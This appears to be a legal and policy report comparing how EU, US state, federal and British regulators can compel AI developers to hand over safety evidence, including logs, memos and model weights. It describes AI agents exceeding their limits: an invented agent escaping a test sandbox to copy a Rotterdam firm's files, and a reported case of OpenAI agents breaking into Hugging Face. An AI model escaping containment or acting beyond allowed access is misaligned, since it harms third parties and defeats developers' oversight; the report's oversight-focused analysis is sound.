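The exemption is a better defence against a fine than against a request for information. The Commission must prove a breach before it can fine a company, but it can demand information by showing only that the answers are necessary to assess compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so the Commission can plausibly argue that it needs to know how an earlier model escaped in order to judge how they manage the risks of the models they sell now.

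## What US and British law can require of AI developers

Most leading AI developers are American, but US law has no general equivalent of the EU AI Office's power to demand their safety evidence. California and New York require developers to publish and report certain information. An official who wants more must use an investigative power, such as a subpoena, that legislators wrote for other purposes. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models only with the developers' consent.

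### What developers must tell California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The bill originally required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

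The developer writes all these documents and chooses what goes into the summaries. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, so a later investigator could still ask for it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

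California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would probably not qualify, unless it had also deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breaches that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in 2026 might therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

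Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be liable. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Under the EU AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a serious danger. Their disclosures may be more useful to an investigator than the official reports, because an employee can reveal which documents exist. The amendments removed contractors from this protection, although a contractor may know as much about a test as the employee who commissioned it.

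### New York's additions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act lacks SB 53's protection for whistle-blowers, but New York's Attorney General runs an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

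| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
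| Express power to demand documents | None | None |
| Express power to inspect premises | None | None |

The new office, known as DIGIT, has one power that resembles licensing. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could cite that phrase to ask for safety evidence. But the Act lists only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court might doubt that legislators meant a registration form to include test logs. The penalty for not filing is also only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

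DIGIT's power to make rules is more promising. DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements, including what companies must report after a critical safety incident, so New York could eventually require much more than a short description. But DIGIT would have to consult the public before making such a rule, which is far slower than sending one company a demand.

New York is still hiring the people who will enforce the Act. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, and the office opened registration on 10 November. A week later the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit can also use older laws on data security and deceptive business practices, as *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026)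 explains.

### The subpoenas behind the state laws

The attorneys general of California and New York can already issue subpoenas. Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code let the Attorney General investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, subpoena documents and witnesses, and send written questions. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows subpoenas in investigations of repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. If a company refuses to comply, the Attorney General in either state can ask a court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The head of New York's Department of Financial Services also has subpoena powers, but legislators wrote them for financial regulation, and the RAISE Act does not extend them to AI.

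The duty to comply with a published framework gives both attorneys general their best way to obtain evidence about a developer's testing. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. An Attorney General who suspects that the company skipped this for one model could subpoena the test logs, the contract with the experts and the messages in which managers discussed the deadline. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the Attorney General would find it much harder to show that the logs would reveal a violation, so the laws give a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

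A subpoena is also a tool for investigations. Neither state has staff who routinely read a developer's records, as federal examiners do at banks, so somebody has to notice a possible problem before an investigation starts.

### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it.

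Congress has considered at least two proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

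Neither had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

Illinois has the most to lose from an override. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), it is the third state with a law on frontier AI and the only one of the three that requires developers to use a third-party evaluator. California and New York both considered this requirement and dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. The Senate draft could still leave regulators better informed overall, because developers that need to avoid a block have a reason to volunteer evidence, as British nuclear operators do at a hold point.

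### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the broadest existing federal power to question AI companies. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order a company to file a special report answering specific questions, even without suspecting it of breaking the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order for such reports, reasoning that an agency may check that a company is obeying the law even if its only motive is "official curiosity". The demand must still be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry.

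In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before release and monitor it afterwards. It also asked how they approve chatbot characters, profit from users' attention, enforce age limits and handle personal data. The orders obliged the companies to compile new answers, as other demands for information do.

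The FTC could ask similar questions about a developer's tests for cyberattacks or deception, especially if the company had advertised its models as safe. It would find it harder to justify questions about a model the company uses only internally, because its authority concerns competition and the treatment of consumers. To send identical questions to ten or more companies, it would also need approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

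The penalty for ignoring an order is small. The statute sets it at $100 a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars a day. The government can also ask a federal court to order the company to answer, and a company that defied the court would risk contempt. Wilfully making a false statement in a report is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

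These studies can be slow. The FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to answer questions in December 2020 and published its staff's findings in September 2024. It took about a year to complete a separate study of AI partnerships, for which it questioned Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The FTC is not allowed to publish the trade secrets it collects, so outsiders usually see only a summary of what the companies disclosed.

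### The reporting duty that President Trump revoked

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered the training of large models directly and stayed in force for a little over a year. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that used, or planned to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests.

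The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry for national defence and collect information for that purpose. Critics objected that Congress passed the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software safety. The government could answer that it needed to know whether a commercial model could help an enemy make weapons.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required companies to answer its follow-up questions. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A future president could try to revive the reporting duty without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps in force the Act's temporary provisions on collecting information.

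The Trump administration has mostly relied on agreements instead. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release. According to CSIS, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The US government can be much more forceful when it treats a model as a sensitive export. On 12 June it issued a directive blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets officials subpoena records and witnesses to enforce export controls. They could use this power to find out who had access to a model, but they would have to interpret it broadly to investigate whether the developer had tested the model properly.

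### When an inspector needs a warrant

If Congress created an AI inspectorate, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would limit the inspectorate's right to enter a developer's offices. The leading case began in 1975, when a federal workplace safety inspector tried to enter the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused him entry because he had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with Barlow, although the statute allowed inspections without a warrant.

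The inspectorate could get a warrant without suspecting the developer of anything. The Court held that an agency can obtain one by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a schedule based on the risks in each industry. The agency can also apply without telling the business, so an AI inspectorate with such a plan could arrive unannounced, though it would have more paperwork than a British workplace inspector.

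The Court treats closely regulated industries differently. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a quarry company in Wisconsin had refused to admit a federal inspector checking on 25 earlier safety violations. The Court upheld inspection without a warrant because mining is dangerous and the law specified which rules applied and how often owners should expect inspectors. This predictability protected owners from arbitrary searches, much as a warrant would.

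AI development would have to join that second group before inspectors could enter without a warrant or consent. The best argument for including it also comes from *Dewey*. The Court said that an industry can qualify without a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might be dangerous enough to need such inspections. If Congress set detailed safety rules for AI developers and a regular timetable of visits, it could argue that AI development was in the same position.

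The main argument against treating AI developers as closely regulated comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels that way. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. It also warned against expanding a narrow exception until it replaced the general rule. Developers would probably win this argument today, because American AI law currently consists mainly of duties to publish and report, which are much lighter than the rules for mines. A detailed federal law could change that, but no Supreme Court decision settles how much regulation would be enough.

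The warrant rule matters less for documents. An agency can subpoena them without a warrant if the company has a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. It is therefore easier for an agency to lawfully obtain test logs from a server than to inspect a laboratory unannounced.

### Disclosure laws and free speech

Companies have also used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to challenge laws that make them write reports. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. Although the assessments would be confidential, the court kept that requirement on hold because it would probably force companies to express opinions on a controversial subject.

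Less than three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked parts of another California law, which required social networks to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. Courts more readily uphold laws that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products.

An AI developer could argue that a prediction about whether its model might cause a catastrophe is an opinion. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a product rather than the merits of anyone's speech, and that test results are facts. California's reply seems stronger, particularly for test results, but a forecast of future risk is closer to an opinion. A subpoena for existing logs is easier to defend because it doesn't require the company to express a view.

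### Britain's institute without legal powers

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it power to enter a developer's premises, demand documents or question employees, so it tests models on terms it agrees with their developers. A company that refused access would break no law, though it might damage its relationship with the government.

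The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election that July, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Ministers then delayed and had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Other British regulators can demand information about part of an AI developer's business. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can demand information about how a company uses personal data and inspect its data processing. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from the online services it regulates and remotely watch a test of their algorithms. Ofcom can fine a company that doesn't comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,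 whichever is higher.

Each regulator can use these powers only for its own functions. Ofcom could examine how a social network tested a chatbot for illegal content, and the Information Commissioner could ask whether a developer trained a model on private messages. Neither could easily justify demanding test results on whether an unreleased model can escape its developer's control.

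## One request for AI test evidence under each law

In this invented example, an American developer was testing an unreleased model in a closed environment on servers in Oregon. In March, an AI agent running on the model found a way onto the internet and copied files from a logistics company in Rotterdam. Two weeks earlier, an engineer in San Francisco had written to her manager that nobody had checked the environment's network controls, but the manager went ahead with the test. The logistics company is now threatening to sue, and the developer's outside lawyers have commissioned a report on the escape. The developer has since trained the model further. It sells earlier models in Europe and has subsidiaries in London and Dublin.

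A regulator asks an AI developer for the raw logs, the engineer's memo, the lawyers' report, the engineer's own account and access to the model as it was in March. Only the EU AI Office and a few American states enforce laws written for developers like this one. The comparison assumes that the other regulators' existing powers also cover the developer.

### The raw logs

The logs are the easiest item to get. Neither legal privilege nor a company's right against self-incrimination protects them. British financial regulators could demand them by production notice, and the US nuclear regulator by subpoena. A bank examiner could simply read them. A British workplace inspector could require staff with access to retrieve them.

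The AI Office could request the logs under Article 91, because they would help show how the developer manages the risks of the models it already sells in the EU. California's Attorney General would have to connect a subpoena to a suspected violation, such as a broken promise in the developer's published framework. Britain's AI Security Institute could ask for the logs but could not compel the developer to hand them over.

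Reading the logs is harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator should therefore demand an explanation of the logs as well as the logs themselves.

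The regulator should also choose the dates the evidence covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. A compulsory demand could also cover the weeks when staff designed the test.

### The engineer's memo

An ordinary memo to a manager is not privileged under any of these laws, but the regulator may not know it exists. The AI Office could request all messages that raised concerns about the test environment, or try specifying search terms and the staff whose files the company must search, as the Commission did with Meta. The AI Office's power to test models does not cover staff correspondence.

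Bank examiners might find the memo while reading other files. British nuclear rules might require the company to disclose the warning without being asked, but only if a safety committee had adopted it as advice and the company intended to reject that advice.

California law might have produced a second record. SB 53 requires large developers to run a channel where employees can raise concerns anonymously, and to give monthly updates on how they are investigating those concerns (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). If the engineer had used that channel, the Attorney General could subpoena its records too.

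### The report commissioned by outside lawyers

The report is the item a regulator is least likely to obtain. British regulators normally could not demand it if the lawyers commissioned it mainly for the threatened lawsuit. The EU's competition rules give less protection. If those rules also apply under the AI Act, the report would be protected only if the developer had produced it exclusively to get legal advice from an independent lawyer entitled to practise in a member state. Lawyers qualified only in America would not count. Even if the lawyers were qualified in the EU, the AI Office would have a good argument for obtaining the report if the developer had also commissioned it to help repair the test environment.

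In the United States, hiring a consultant through lawyers does not guarantee that the consultant's report stays secret either. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order requiring the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Bank examiners have a further advantage, because a bank can show them a privileged report without losing the right to withhold it from others.

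A regulator that can't get the report may be able to order a substitute. British financial regulators could require a skilled person to investigate the same escape at the developer's expense, and ONR could direct a nuclear operator to reassess its safety case. Either would take time, so the regulator would first need to make sure the developer kept the logs and the March version of the model.

### The engineer's account

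British workplace and nuclear inspectors can require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and sign the answers. The FCA can compel an interview once it has appointed investigators, and bank examiners can question a bank's officers and agents under oath. This engineer works in San Francisco, so California's Attorney General is much better placed to question her than a British inspector. She could refuse to answer a question if the answer might incriminate her, but not just to protect her employer.

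The AI Office could not make the engineer answer questions. It could ask the company who approved the test and what warnings that person had received, and fine the company for a misleading reply. But the company's lawyers would probably draft the reply, and the engineer might never see it. The Office's power to question staff during an inspection covers only certain AI systems and premises in the EU, so it would not help in San Francisco.

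If she had resigned, a British inspector could still question her as a witness. Article 91 applies only to the provider, though she could choose to contact the AI Office through its whistle-blower channel.

### The model as it was in March

The AI Office has the strongest power. Under Article 92 it can demand access to a model's weights and source code and run its own tests on the model. None of the older regimes expressly provides for access to weights. A British workplace inspector can test an article on the premises that appears to have caused danger, but a court might not accept that weights on a server in Oregon count as such an article.

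The developer could object that the AI Act does not cover a model it never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that a regulator may need to know what an internal model can do and how the company uses it before it can show that the law applies, but it can't compel that information until it has shown that the law applies.

The March version may also no longer exist. The AI Office has no express power to order a developer to keep an old version of a model. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and still could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Investigators who can't query the model can study what the agents did, but they can't rerun the test to see whether a different safeguard would have stopped the agents.

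### The regimes compared

| Regime | Documents | Interviews | Entry | Expert review at the firm's expense | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace inspectors | Yes | Yes, anyone with relevant information | Yes, without a court warrant | No | Up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| British nuclear inspectors | Yes | Yes, anyone with relevant information | Yes, without a court warrant except for homes | The operator must reassess its own safety case if directed | Up to two years in prison; ONR can also withhold consent |
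| US nuclear regulator | Yes, from anyone by subpoena | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, including resident inspectors | Sometimes, as a condition of approval | Contempt of court; licensees also risk fines or losing their licence |
| British financial regulators | Yes | Yes, once they appoint investigators | By police with a warrant | Yes | Punishment as for contempt of court |
| US bank examiners | Yes | Yes, under oath | Yes | No, though banks pay fees for OCC examinations | Up to a year in prison for wilfully disobeying a subpoena |
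| European Commission, competition law | Yes | Explanations from staff during inspections | Yes | No | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| EU AI Office, models | Yes, from the provider | No express power | No express power | No, the Commission pays | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Office, certain AI systems | Yes | During inspections | Business premises in the EU | No, but it can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules | The same maximum fine, plus daily penalties |
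| Attorneys general of California and New York | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by subpoena | No power under the AI laws | No | Contempt if the company defies a court order |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | None |

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives the AI Office an express right to enter premises. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the Office's powers over model providers when it describes them as similar to those of national product regulators, which can inspect premises unannounced and reverse-engineer samples.

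### When the evidence is in another country

The servers in Oregon would be a particular problem for a British regulator because of a case about the American company KBR, Inc. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which was investigating the company's British subsidiary, served it with a notice under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the SFO demand documents and makes refusal a crime. The subsidiary supplied some documents but said its parent held others in the United States. When officers of the parent came to London for a meeting that July, the SFO handed one of them a second notice, addressed to the parent.

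The High Court upheld the second notice because it thought the parent had a sufficient connection with Britain. All five UK Supreme Court judges disagreed in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). They started from the presumption that British statutes do not apply abroad. Section 2(3) contains no words that displace that presumption, and its history suggested that Parliament expected the SFO to get foreign evidence through cooperation with other countries. That system has safeguards, including rules on how investigators may use documents and when they must return them. The judges thought it unlikely that Parliament had let the SFO avoid those safeguards by threatening a foreign company with prosecution. They also rejected the "sufficient connection" test because it would have meant rewriting the statute.

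After the ruling, the SFO can still make a British company produce documents it holds on a foreign server, as Morrison & Foerster's *Serious Fraud Office document requests not effective against non-UK companies* (2021) points out. In the invented example, the London subsidiary would have to hand over any logs it held in Oregon. A regulator with a power worded like section 2(3) probably could not demand logs that only the American parent held. It is less clear whether the regulator could demand the parent's logs if London staff could open them but the subsidiary did not control them.

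KBR, Inc had never carried on business in Britain, so a developer that sold its models there directly might have a weaker defence. The judges also warned against assuming that different statutes have the same reach. Parliament could avoid most of this uncertainty by expressly covering foreign developers in a British AI law, much as the EU AI Act does for providers based outside the EU. Even then, officials could not collect the logs from Oregon themselves. They would depend on the developer complying to keep its customers, or on help from American authorities.

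Digital evidence is also easy to copy and alter. The European Commission requires anyone who sends it documents electronically under the AI Act to attach a qualified electronic signature. The signature identifies who signed a file and can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the log was complete when the developer sent it. To check that, a regulator would need access to the original system. ONR's inspectors have this kind of access to the computers behind a nuclear site's records.

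### Changing models, scarce specialists and the risk of theft

*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) observes that the bank credit scorecards financial supervisors used to inspect were short lists of factors with fixed weights, whereas AI models change continually. The closest safeguard against such changes is an order to leave evidence undisturbed. British workplace inspectors can give one on the spot, and the Commission can order online platforms to keep documents. The AI Office needs a similar power over models.

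The AI Office has two ways to keep up with a changing model. The Commission's implementing regulation provides for developers to share information in real time for a period the Commission sets. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if a model's systemic risks change significantly. Both depend on staff who can recognise an important change, and neither can recover a version the developer has deleted.

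Existing laws let regulators that are short of specialists use outside experts. British workplace inspectors can bring one with them, financial regulators can order a skilled-person review, and the AI Office can appoint experts from its scientific panel. These powers help only if suitable, independent experts are available.

Theft is the hardest problem. A regulator that collected model weights from several developers, or stored test results explaining how to make a weapon, would become an attractive target for hackers. Officials can be punished for leaking files under confidentiality duties, but those duties don't keep hackers out.

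The best answer is to examine the most dangerous material where it already is. Banks inspected on site by the European Central Bank provide a lockable office and read-only access to their systems. In some American patent cases, experts read source code on the owner's secured computers, take no copies away and have every visit logged. An AI regulator could examine weights in the same way, though the developer might learn something about its tests, and the regulator would still need secure storage for its notes and results. No regime described here solves the problem for a regulator that must keep the weights itself.

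### What researchers and legislators have proposed

Researchers proposed giving AI regulators powers to obtain information well before the EU's took effect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose contributors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that self-regulation would not be enough. It proposed disclosure rules, monitoring, whistle-blower protection and an authority that could identify and punish violations. It also considered investigative powers, site visits and licences for deploying or even developing the most capable models.

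*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles because detailed rules would soon be out of date. It calls for regulators and outside experts to supervise developers closely, and discusses stationing regulators in developers' offices. This approach would require strong powers to demand information, since an official can't judge whether a company met a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" without seeing how it worked.

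Peter Wills goes further in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He proposes a law prohibiting companies from training models above a certain size unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees at any level, observe meetings and delay a release. In the invented example, a supervisor at the meeting where the manager approved the test might have heard the engineer's warning before the agent escaped. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could become too close to companies, use their discretion arbitrarily or gradually expand their remit. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* also treats capture by the industry as a central problem, and presents banking as a more useful precedent than nuclear power.

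Other proposals focus on incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers define in advance what counts as an incident and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body could compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. To protect developers, the body could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to limit it to that incident.

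Their proposal suits the invented example best because aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, and an equivalent rule would require the developer to keep the March version of its model. But an agency that acts only after an accident would not have read the engineer's memo in time to prevent one.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, would instead require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier. The requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records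 at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act would also make loss of control a reportable incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody is harmed. Under that interpretation, the developer in the example would have to report the escape, which California's narrower definition might not require. The verifier could read the logs and the memo, but would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

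Leicht, in *Send Them In*, also prefers outside evaluators to officials. He argues that the American government lacks the necessary talent, that safety staff would stop talking if officials joined their Slack channels, and that placing officials inside private companies is too intrusive. The government would back his evaluators, at first through White House pressure rather than a law, so their access would depend on who was in office. *The Law of Stop* (2026) instead calls for enforceable rights for outside evaluators to inspect models, test protocols and safety cases, and to get answers from the supervising authority.

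### Cost, secrecy and frank writing

Any of these schemes would take up the time of developers' engineering, legal and security staff, and leave evaluators less time for other research. Inspections also require a lot of labour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Brundage and colleagues as saying that their most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". But missing a fault can also cost money and time. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

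Secrecy is a stronger objection to on-site inspectors than to written demands. An inspector working in a developer's office may overhear plans unrelated to safety, and might later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating evaluators from unrelated work, restricting what they take away and imposing a waiting period before they can work for a rival. They point out that evaluators under these restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

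The objection about frank writing is harder to answer. If the engineer had expected a regulator to read her memo, she might have spoken to her manager instead of writing it. Under voluntary schemes, a developer that gives evaluators access also risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a less open competitor avoids. Compulsory access would remove that unfairness but could still lead staff to write less.

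Regulators can partly compensate by requiring companies to keep records, as nuclear licences do, and by questioning people about what they did not write down. Use immunity could make their answers more candid. An engineer who expects an inquiry also has a reason to put a warning about a test in writing, because the memo will show that she gave it if the test goes wrong.
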